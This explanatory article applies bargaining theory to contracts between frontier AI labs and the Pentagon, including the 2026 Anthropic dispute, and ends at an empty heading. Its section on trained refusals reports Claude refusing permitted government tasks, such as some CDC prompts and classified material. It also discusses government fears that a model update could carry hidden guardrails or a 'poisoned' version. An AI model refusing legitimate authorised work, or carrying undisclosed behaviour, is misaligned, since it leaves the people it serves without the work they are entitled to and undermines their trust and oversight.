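# Bargaining power between frontier AI labs and their military and government customers

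## What frontier labs sell to governments, and through whom

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. Governments buy access to those models for office work, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning. The two sides bargain over price, what the customer may do with a model, and who decides when they disagree. Four American labs signed agreements with the US military in 2025: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok and has since become part of SpaceX. The customer with the fullest public record is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.

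Leverage is the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose more without a deal. Dependence is how much one side would lose if the other stopped dealing with it. An agency that runs its intelligence reporting on a single lab's model, with no other model ready, depends on that lab. This gives the lab leverage as long as it can afford to lose the agency's business. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", and that it would have been a mistake even without a dispute with the supplier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

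### What the models do

Most of the products that frontier labs sell to governments are large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes such a model as an algorithmic system that learns patterns and associations in language from massive datasets, then quickly produces text and actions that resemble a person's. With access to tools, it can work as an agent, carrying out a task without a person directing each step.

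The largest documented military use, by number of users, is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a web portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Gemini was the first model on the portal, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon expected staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

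A headcount like this is a poor guide to dependence. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, because users of GenAI.mil could not build agents or connect the portal to their email. An office could probably replace such a tool fairly easily, but a headquarters that has built a model into its daily intelligence work would find it harder to replace.

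Intelligence and planning make up the second group of uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude. The Pentagon has given little detail. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reports that Michael has spoken in general terms of machines that digest more intelligence than a human analyst could, and of predicting what a force might need in a conflict.

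Targeting is the most contested use, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that report and adds that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer is plausible given how soldiers' requests reach the model.

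### One request, from analyst to model

Suppose that in 2025 an analyst on a classified network wants a summary of a week's reports about a foreign port. The analyst opens software from Palantir, a data-analytics company, rather than using Claude directly. Palantir acts as an integrator, which means it builds the system through which a government uses a lab's model. Its software gathers the relevant reports and sends them, with the question, to Claude, which runs on computers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The answer returns to the analyst through Palantir's software.

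In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that customers would be able to use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, supported by Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running models. The system would run in a Palantir environment that the Defense Information Systems Agency, a Pentagon body, had accredited at Impact Level 6. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers classified material up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

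Each link in the chain has an owner, and each owner has some means of interrupting the service.

| Link | Owner, for Claude in 2025 | How the owner could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| User | The Pentagon or an intelligence agency | Order staff to stop, or block access |
| Integrator's software | Palantir | Take the model out of its platform, or send requests to a different one |
| Model | Anthropic | Decline to supply the next version |
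| Cloud provider | AWS | Stop hosting the model |
| Accredited network | The Pentagon | Withhold approval from a provider or a new version |

Most of the entries in the last column follow from ownership and have never been tested publicly. The customer's power was tested on 27 February 2026, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the government's personnel office immediately blocked Claude.

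Anthropic owns its model but has limited control over it after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company's role in deployment ends when it hands a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type into it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new version before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic still has a contract that forbids certain uses, and it can withhold the next model.

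Some cloud providers have a financial interest in which models the government uses. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing, discloses that AWS and Google each own at least 10% of the company's stock. AWS would therefore damage its own investment by dropping Claude, while Google part-owns a company whose product competes with Gemini for the same military customer. The cloud also helped to decide which lab got into classified work first. A defense official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. In February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model on the classified networks. Part of Anthropic's early position therefore came from whose data centres the Pentagon already used, regardless of the model's quality.

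Other chains involve fewer companies. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, so it supplies both the model and the hosting, and the Pentagon's own portal, GenAI.mil, replaces the integrator. Open-weight models remove the lab from the chain, because the lab publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with enough hardware can then run it. Meta offered its open-weight Llama models to defence partners in 2024, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. A government that holds such a model still needs computers and an accredited network, but not the lab's consent to keep running it.

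### How governments buy

The best-known purchases are the prototype agreements of July 2025, in which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling", to develop agentic workflows for national security work (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement. It doesn't commit the government to pay anything, and a lab that receives few orders earns little. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements ran for two years, which caps each at an average of $100 million a year. The four agreements together could cost the Pentagon at most $800 million, and the announcement gave no figure for money spent. Press reports often lose the distinction between a ceiling and a payment. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, wrote that each contract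 was worth "up to" $200 million, but seven months later Defense One wrote of a $200 million contract.

The legal form of the awards makes the true figure hard for outsiders to find. According to the journalist Jack Poulson, the OpenAI and Anthropic awards were "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. They are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database. The Intercept had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it blacked out.

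Those pages describe something closer to a joint project than a software sale. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, forecast risks, and take part in simulated exercises. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. Each side thus learns a good deal about what the other needs, and the contract ceilings don't measure how much that knowledge is worth in a negotiation.

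The parties to a prototype agreement can also expand it. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs on 27 February 2026 to cover classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The amended agreement also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. At the same time, Anthropic's talks on new terms failed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

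A second route is a licence that the government buys through an integrator. The main example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that combines data from many military sources and that US forces use in targeting. Public money paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others are tools inside it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, but that figure does not show the price of the language models.

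Under a licence of this kind the lab may have no direct contract with the people who use its model. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms. The partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its rules reached the military only indirectly. Palantir's position is more secure. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that in spring 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a formal programme of record. That status normally brings a programme its own place in the defence budget. The Pentagon can keep the platform while changing the models inside it, and by September 2026 Michael said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude.

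Government-wide deals are the third form. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced a deal with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government. Prices under such deals can be nominal. The technology site Built In ran a headline about why so many companies were selling AI products to the government for $1. A lab that sells at that price earns almost nothing directly but gains many users, though it may not keep them. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies, immediately after the president's order.

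It is hardest to tell which companies bargained well in the newest agreements, because outsiders have not seen the contracts. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The eight were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. They include a chip designer and companies that rent out computing as well as labs, so the Pentagon now has its own agreements with firms at several points in the supply chain. Reflection had not yet released a model publicly. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and asked whether any of the eight had received language that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

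### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- 2018: Google leaves Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for AI on the battlefield, after staff protests, and Palantir takes its place.
- November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and AWS offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling.
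- 27 February 2026: Talks with Anthropic fail; the president bans its products from federal agencies, and the defense secretary orders its designation as a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government work on security grounds.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks.
- 27 August and 25 September 2026: A federal court in California rules the ban and one designation unlawful, then an appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation under a different law; the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the appeal as ongoing in November.

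## How bargaining power is worked out

When a lab and a government agency negotiate, the terms depend largely on what each would have if the talks failed. Sociologists and economists have studied this problem since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with examples like house sales, wage disputes and printing contracts. Their work leads to a short formula for the price of a model. The same reasoning extends to usage terms, which restrict what a customer may do with the model.

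### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) treats power as something one party has over another, and equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants something A can provide, and shrinks the more easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the costs of switching. An agency may badly want a model and still depend very little on its supplier, if it could have an equally good one tomorrow at no extra cost.

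The two sides usually depend on each other, and equal dependence still gives each power over the other. If a lab earns half its revenue from an agency that cannot work without its model, each can push the other to accept a lot that it would rather avoid. Two parties who barely need each other are just as evenly matched, but neither can extract much. Emerson measured one side's advantage by the difference between the two dependences.

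He also derived four ways for the weaker party to improve its position. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find other sources of it. It can make the stronger party value the relationship more, usually by offering status or money. Or it can cut off the stronger party's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. The Pentagon added sources through its eight agreements of May 2026. The General Services Administration acts more like a union when it buys for many agencies at once, because a lab that can't reach a deal with it has fewer separate federal customers to try.

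Emerson distinguished all of these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands hurt less. A lab does this when its managers come to accept a military use they once forbade. The lab still depends on the customer as much as before, and the next demand may be harder to accept.

### Dividing the gain

Emerson explained which way dependence shifts power but left the size of the effect to experiment. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) had already derived an exact division for two parties who could both gain from a deal. He set the value of no deal at zero for each side, so that only gains over that fallback count. He then listed conditions that a settlement between rational parties should meet: no other settlement should be better for both, parties in identical positions should get the same, and removing settlements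 the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice.

Nash proved that only one settlement meets all these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose a deal produces a total gain of 50, in money that the parties can divide as they like. A split of 30 and 20 gives a product of 600, while an even split gives 625, the highest possible. When money can change hands, each side therefore gets its fallback plus half the total gain, so the party with the better fallback still ends up with more.

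This result depends on the conditions. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the condition about striking options off the list and reaches a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two rules agree when the parties can divide the money freely, because each could then have hoped for all of it. They can disagree when the buyer has a spending ceiling. Suppose the lab's costs are 10 and the buyer would pay up to 60, but the ceiling is 40. Nash's rule still gives a price of 35, since the ceiling removes only prices that the parties would not have chosen. The other rule gives 28.75, because the lab could have gained at most 30, while the buyer could still have gained 50. The Pentagon's prototype agreements all had ceilings, so the difference could matter there.

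Nash did not describe any actual haggling. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did so in 1982, with a model in which the parties take turns to make offers and each round of delay makes the deal worth less to them. A party accepts an offer if it is at least as good as refusing and making the next offer itself. Let *a* be the fraction of the deal's value that the lab keeps after one round of delay, and *b* the fraction that the buyer keeps. Call the lab's share *x* when it makes the offer, and the buyer's share *y* when the buyer does. The lab must leave the buyer at least *by*, so *x* = 1 − *by*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *ax*. Solving the two equations gives

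*x* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*).

If each round of delay reduces the value of the gain by 10% for the lab and 5% for the buyer, then *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.95, and the lab gets about 34% of the gain even though it makes the first offer. If both sides are equally patient, the shares approach one half as the rounds get shorter. A lab that is running out of cash, or an agency with a military operation under way, can therefore get less than half of the gain even when its fallback is no weaker than the other side's.

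The economist Eric Rasmusen derives an equal split in a different way. In his model, tough bargaining raises the risk that talks break down. A party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which moves the shares back towards equality.

### Investments that a party cannot recover

Fallbacks can change after the parties sign. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the press owner $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer on the site would pay $3,500. The publisher can now claim that business is bad and cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner's best choice is to accept. If there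 were no other customer on the site, the publisher could cut the payment by up to $3,000 a day before the owner would do better to move the machine.

Economists call this hold-up, meaning that one side exploits an investment that the other cannot recover. Klein (1988) uses the term in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, looking back on the argument. The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. If no other press is available, even a short interruption causes the newspaper heavy losses, so the owner can get a higher price by inventing breakdowns or threatening to remove the press. The threat works even if it is illegal, because the newspaper cannot wait for a court to rule.

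Klein and colleagues offered this as a possible reason why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, since a book can wait for another printer more easily than a newspaper can. A headquarters that uses a model in its daily intelligence reporting is like the newspaper, because it cannot easily wait for another supplier.

Hold-up can arise even when many suppliers compete at the outset. Oliver Williamson's *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009) describes how a contest among many bidders can turn into an exchange between a few parties once one or both sides have made investments that are worth much less elsewhere. Such investments include equipment, skills learned on the job, and capacity built for one customer. For example, a lab may train a special version of its model for classified work, and an agency may train its staff on that version and write software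 around it. Williamson reported that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of his wider theory by 2006, with broadly favourable results. Those tests mostly concern how companies organise their dealings, including what they make and what they buy. They support the claim that such investments matter, but provide much less evidence about how the parties divide the gains.

All the remedies have drawbacks. One party can buy the other, or they can sign a long contract and rely on the courts. They can also rely on the fear of losing future business, which Klein and colleagues thought was a major safeguard in practice. A buyer can keep a second supplier in reserve, though it may be paying for capacity it needs only to protect its bargaining position. Or it can ask for a less specialised product and accept some loss of performance, as an agency does if it insists on software that works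 with any lab's model.

In *Designing Contract Modification*, Choi and Triantis (2026) argue that contracts should set damages below the full loss from a breach, so that a party that needs new terms because circumstances have changed can credibly threaten to break the contract. A duty to renegotiate in good faith then limits the use of that threat for hold-up.

### One large buyer and a few labs

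A market with a single buyer is a monopsony. Emerson's example was a market with a single seller, in which many house builders can borrow from only one lender. Each builder depends heavily on the lender, but the lender can manage without any one of them, and the builders would welcome a rival lender. Arms makers who can sell only to their own country's army are in much the same position as the builders.

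A frontier lab depends less on the Pentagon, because it can sell the same general model to companies and the public. The Pentagon is close to being the only buyer only for products that a lab makes specially for it, such as a version approved for classified networks. But few companies can supply a frontier model, and in February 2026 only Anthropic had one on those networks. The market for that product was then close to what Nash called "monopoly versus monopsony". Neither side had a good alternative ready, so both could have accepted a wide range of prices.

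A large buyer can also influence how many sellers it faces. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards gave four labs a reason to prepare for military work. That should have weakened each lab's later bargaining position, but it did not do so in time for the talks with Anthropic.

Some sellers want the Pentagon's business for reasons other than the price. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which he ranked among the most significant obstacles. His work predates the 2026 dispute and covers firms of all sizes, so it can't show how much a frontier lab would give up to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

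### A formula for the price

Nash's equal split gives a price once each side's fallback has a value. C is the lab's cost of serving the buyer, including what its computers would earn from other customers. G is the capability gap, or how much more the lab's model is worth to the buyer than the best substitute the buyer may use. S is the switching cost, which covers the money, time and lost performance of moving to that substitute. L is the other business the lab loses if talks fail. We assume for now that the substitute also sells at C.

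If talks fail, the buyer pays C for the substitute, does without G and bears S. It therefore prefers the lab's model at any price below C + G + S. The lab loses L if talks fail, so it prefers a deal at any price above C − L. The distance between these two limits is the total gain, G + S + L. An equal split puts the price, *p*, halfway between them:

*p* = ½[(C + G + S) + (C − L)] = C + ½(G + S − L).

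The numbers below are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | C | G | S | L | Lab's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, costly to switch | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| The same, with other business at risk | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | −20 | 60 | 20 |
| Small gap, cheap to switch | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

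At a price of 35, the lab earns 25 more than its costs, and the buyer pays 25 less than the most it would have paid.

Raising L to 30 lowers the price by 15, even though the model is as good as before and just as hard to replace. The lab now earns only 10 above its costs, but it also keeps business worth 30 that it would otherwise lose, so it would prefer a price below cost to no deal. If L were larger than G and S together, the agreed price would be below cost.

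In the last row, the total gain to be divided has fallen from 50 to 10, and the lab earns 5 above its costs. Its price is 20 lower, with 12.5 of the drop due to the smaller capability gap and 7.5 to the lower switching cost. A lab can therefore lose leverage even when its own model improves, if substitutes improve faster.

Assuming that the substitute sells at C is reasonable when several rivals compete, but a lone rival could charge more. If it charged 20 instead of 10, the buyer's highest price would rise to 70 and the agreed price to 40, so the first lab would gain from its rival's market power. The agreed price would also rise to 40 if the substitute still cost 10 but the first lab could earn 10 more by renting its computers to somebody else.

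Hold-up enters the formula through S, which can grow as an agency uses a model. Before the agency has built anything around the model, S is zero and the price in the first row would be 25. After a year of use, S may be 20, and the lab can ask for 35. A lab might therefore sell cheaply at first to create switching costs. The nominal prices of the government-wide deals in 2025 fit that strategy, but they also fit an ordinary promotion. The lab also faces a risk, because C excludes money already spent on security approvals, which is gone whether or not the lab makes a deal. If the lab had spent 12 on approvals and the agreed price turned out to be 15, it would recover only 5 of the 12.

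### Usage terms as part of the price

A restriction on use makes a deal worth less to the buyer, much as a higher price does. In the first row of the table, the total gain is 50. If the lab insists on forbidding a military use that is worth 15 to the buyer, the buyer's highest price falls from 60 to 45. The lab's lowest price is still 10, so both sides still gain from a deal. An equal split now gives a price of 27.5 instead of 35, so the lab bears half of the buyer's loss through the lower price.

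Whether the restriction should be in the contract depends on how much the lab values it. Suppose it is worth 25 to the lab, perhaps because staff would otherwise leave or because its managers think the use is wrong. Each side then gains 30 over its fallback at a price of 15, compared with 25 each without the restriction. If it is worth only 5 to the lab, each side gains 20 with the restriction, so both would do better if the lab dropped it and charged 35. On this reasoning, leverage affects the price but not the usage terms.

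Choi and Triantis (2024), in *How Bargaining Power Affects Non-Price Terms in Contracts*, call this the conventional view in law and economics, whereas practitioners often explain contract terms by bargaining power. They study cases in which parties value a term differently and each knows only its own valuation. They also separate three things that people call bargaining power: a lack of competition, the ability to dictate terms, and the ability to commit not to renegotiate. Private information is a serious problem for usage terms, because the Pentagon cannot observe whether a lab values its objection at 5 or 25, and the lab has a reason to exaggerate.

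The conventional view also requires a price that can change. Nash gave an example of two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, as part of what he trades for a pen, a toy and a knife. If they had money, Bill would keep the ball and pay cash, and their combined gain would be 18 instead of 17. Similarly, when an agency has a fixed budget or pays every lab the same, one side may give up a usage term that it values more than the other side does, because it has nothing else to offer. The four awards of July 2025 had identical ceilings although the labs had different usage policies, which suggests that the ceilings, at least, did not reflect those differences.

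### Why talks fail when both sides could gain

Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational and know each other's preferences. Such parties would always reach a deal worth 50 to them. Actual negotiators sometimes fail to do so, and the economist Thomas Schelling identified several reasons in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

A party can gain bargaining power by limiting its own options. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, he must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A public statement can have the same effect, with the speaker's reputation at stake instead of the $5,000. Amodei's public statement on the 2026 talks, for example, would have made any later retreat visible to staff and customers. But if both parties commit to incompatible positions,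 there is no deal. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) presents a formal model in which incompatible demands lead to delay and then to costly concessions, so a breakdown may be temporary.

Precedent can make a small concession damaging. Suppose the Pentagon gains 50 from a deal but loses 15 by accepting a restriction in it. If four other labs then obtain the same clause, the Pentagon loses 75 across the five contracts, more than it gained from the first deal. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations under way has an advantage, because it can convincingly explain that giving in would hurt it too much. Secrecy weakens this effect, because a concession that nobody else learns of sets no precedent. The terms of the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are unpublished, so it could in principle have made different concessions to different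 companies, although security is also an ordinary reason for secrecy.

Either side may also misjudge a fallback. Suppose the buyer in the first row of the table believes it can switch at no cost, when switching would cost 20. It thinks its highest price is 40, so it turns down an offer of 45 that would have left it 15 better off. A lab makes the same kind of mistake if it underestimates L and holds out for too high a price.

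Finally, one party may refuse to give up a principle whatever it is offered. This alone need not prevent a deal. If a lab will never drop a restriction that lowers the deal's value to the buyer by 15, the two can still agree, because 35 of the gain of 50 remains. A deal becomes impossible if the restriction lowers that value by more than 50, or if the buyer also has a principle at stake, such as that no supplier may limit what the buyer does within the law. Schelling noted that negotiators can sometimes find wording that lets an opponent concede while appearing consistent with an earlier position.

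The failure of the talks with Anthropic in February 2026 is consistent with all of these explanations. The two sides may plausibly have disagreed on principle, since the talks concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's amended agreement of the same day suggests that the Pentagon may have had a better fallback than Anthropic expected. The Pentagon may also have underestimated how hard it would be to replace Anthropic.

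### Limits of the formula

The most important omission from Nash's 1950 paper is coercion. The paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent, but a government can do a great deal to a company without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

The formula includes the harm to the lab as L, but carrying out a threat usually harms the government too. If that harm is K, the price becomes C + ½(G + S + K − L). With L at 30 and K at 10, the price is 25 instead of 20. The threat also lowers the price only if the lab believes it, and Schelling pointed out that the party making a threat often has no reason to carry it out once it has failed to deter. If the lab expects an even chance that a judge will block a sanction before it does any harm, the expected harm falls from 30 to 15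 and, leaving K aside, the price rises from 20 to 27.5.

The outcome of bargaining is harder to predict when each side can hurt the other during talks. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added this possibility to Rubinstein's model and showed that the extended model can have several equilibria, while the original has one. So a long dispute between a lab and a government can end in quite different ways from the same starting position.

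Nash's formula may also overstate the value of an alternative that a party can use only by walking away. If a deal is worth 100, and without it the buyer could get 20 elsewhere and the lab would get nothing, the formula gives the buyer 20 plus half of the remaining 80, for a total of 60. In a model of alternating offers with equally patient parties, the buyer gets about 50, because nobody believes it would give up 50 to collect 20. A substitute that an agency already runs alongside the lab's model has more effect, because the agency then loses less with each week of delay.

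An equal split is not guaranteed either. If the lab is less patient and gets 34% of the gain, as in the earlier example, the price in the first row of the table is about 27 instead of 35. The officials and executives who negotiate for each side also have interests of their own. An official whose career depends on reaching an agreement may accept terms that the agency as a whole would refuse.

Outsiders cannot measure most of these quantities. The same model may have a large G for analysing intelligence and almost none for drafting emails, and both sides have reasons to misstate S and L. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which way a change in circumstances will move the terms than for estimating what a particular agency pays.

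## What a lab controls after the sale: usage terms, refusals and updates

A lab can keep some control over a model it has sold by writing rules for its use, training it to refuse certain requests, choosing when to release and retire versions, cutting off access, and knowing more than the customer about how the model works. How much control it keeps depends mainly on where the model runs. A commercial chatbot runs on computers the lab manages, but an analyst on a classified network uses a copy the lab has handed over.

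| Point of control | Model served from the lab's own systems | Model installed on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | The lab can look for breaches and suspend the user | The lab relies on the customer's word |
| Refusals | Training, plus filters that the lab can change at any time | Training, which stays fixed until the next version |
| Updates and retirement | The lab chooses the date | The customer tests each version and can keep the old one |
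| Continued access | The lab can end it at once | The lab can withhold only support and later versions |
| Knowledge | The lab knows the model and can monitor its use | The lab knows the model but cannot see its use |

The last column describes how Claude Gov works, based on findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Other labs may have negotiated different arrangements.

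### Usage terms

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. Claude Gov includes software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic would therefore learn of a breach only from someone else, such as an integrator, a whistleblower or a journalist.

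A lab can get into trouble with a government customer just by asking how its model is used. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude. Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of a court hearing on 30 July, that the government's lawyer, James Harlow, took this as questioning whether the use was proper. Harlow said no company executive had any business asking. Amodei had by then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government identified no step the company had taken to stop it.

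### Refusals trained into the model

A model's refusals still work when the lab cannot see what users type. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain requests, such as those for help making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of general principles and values. The federal appeals court in Washington described both methods in an opinion listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once.

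Users notice a refusal immediately. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice or negligence. Harlow nevertheless cited the episode as an example of the Pentagon's fear that a guardrail would block a permitted task when lives depended on it. A model that answered badly instead of refusing would be harder to detect, because the user might blame the question or the data.

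Refusals are also imprecise. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly because its standard models may refuse to handle classified material. A model may also fail to recognise mass surveillance, because a programme could consist of a million ordinary requests, each to summarise one person's records, and no single request would show the scale. A lab that wants to prevent mass surveillance through training alone would have to make the model refuse much legitimate work. The customer can then reject that version or buy from a competitor.

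### Updates and retirements

A lab can change a model on its own servers overnight, and customers may notice only that the answers are different. It cannot do this on a classified network. There, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the tests before approval give the new model realistic prompts and compare its answers with set baselines and with people's responses. The installed copy keeps running even if Anthropic retires that version commercially, so the lab's power lies in its ability to delay or withhold the next version.

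By July 2026 the government's case rested largely on model updates. Harlow told the court that the army can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with a frontier model, and that each new version might contain an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were any different, since each shipment could contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that this was true of every frontier lab's models.

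Both points are sound. Testers can try only the prompts they think of, so they could miss a rare or hidden behaviour, but this is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a military buyer should have the right to keep a chosen version of a model ("pinning") and to go back to an earlier one. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments. Pinning protects the buyer from unwelcome changes, but the buyer also forgoes improvements, and Harlow said the Pentagon needs the latest models. The more a buyer needs the latest models, the more leverage the lab keeps after installation.

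### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

A lab that serves a model from its own systems can suspend an account at any time. A central dispute in court was whether Anthropic could do the same on a Pentagon network, and the government changed its answer several times.

In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. On 17 March he told the court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so. A week later he filed a second declaration that left out this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

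Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change a running model, and that an installed model does not change on its own. Michael had meanwhile filed another declaration in that case, again listing ways for Anthropic to affect a model after delivery, including through Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company answered that these engineers could reach a model only if the Pentagon let them in, and would then work under Pentagon supervision.

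On the narrow technical question, the evidence strongly supports Anthropic's position that it could not shut Claude off remotely. The government had never described a mechanism for doing so, and by August, when the district court ruled, it no longer disputed the point and was arguing instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. In September the appeals court ruled for the government on one designation. Its summary of the risk cited the restrictions trained into Claude and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, and did not depend on a remote shut-off.

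### What each side knows

A lab knows how it trained a model, where the model fails in testing and what the next version can do. It could exaggerate a weakness to justify a restriction, or play one down to win a sale, and the customer might not find out for a long time. The customer's main protections are independent tests and a second supplier's model for comparison.

The customer has private knowledge too, since only the Pentagon knows which tasks it gives an installed model and how well the model does them. The engineers OpenAI agreed to place inside military commands bring expertise to the Pentagon and will presumably learn a good deal about how it uses the model, though secrecy rules may stop them from telling OpenAI.

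### The negotiation up to 27 February 2026

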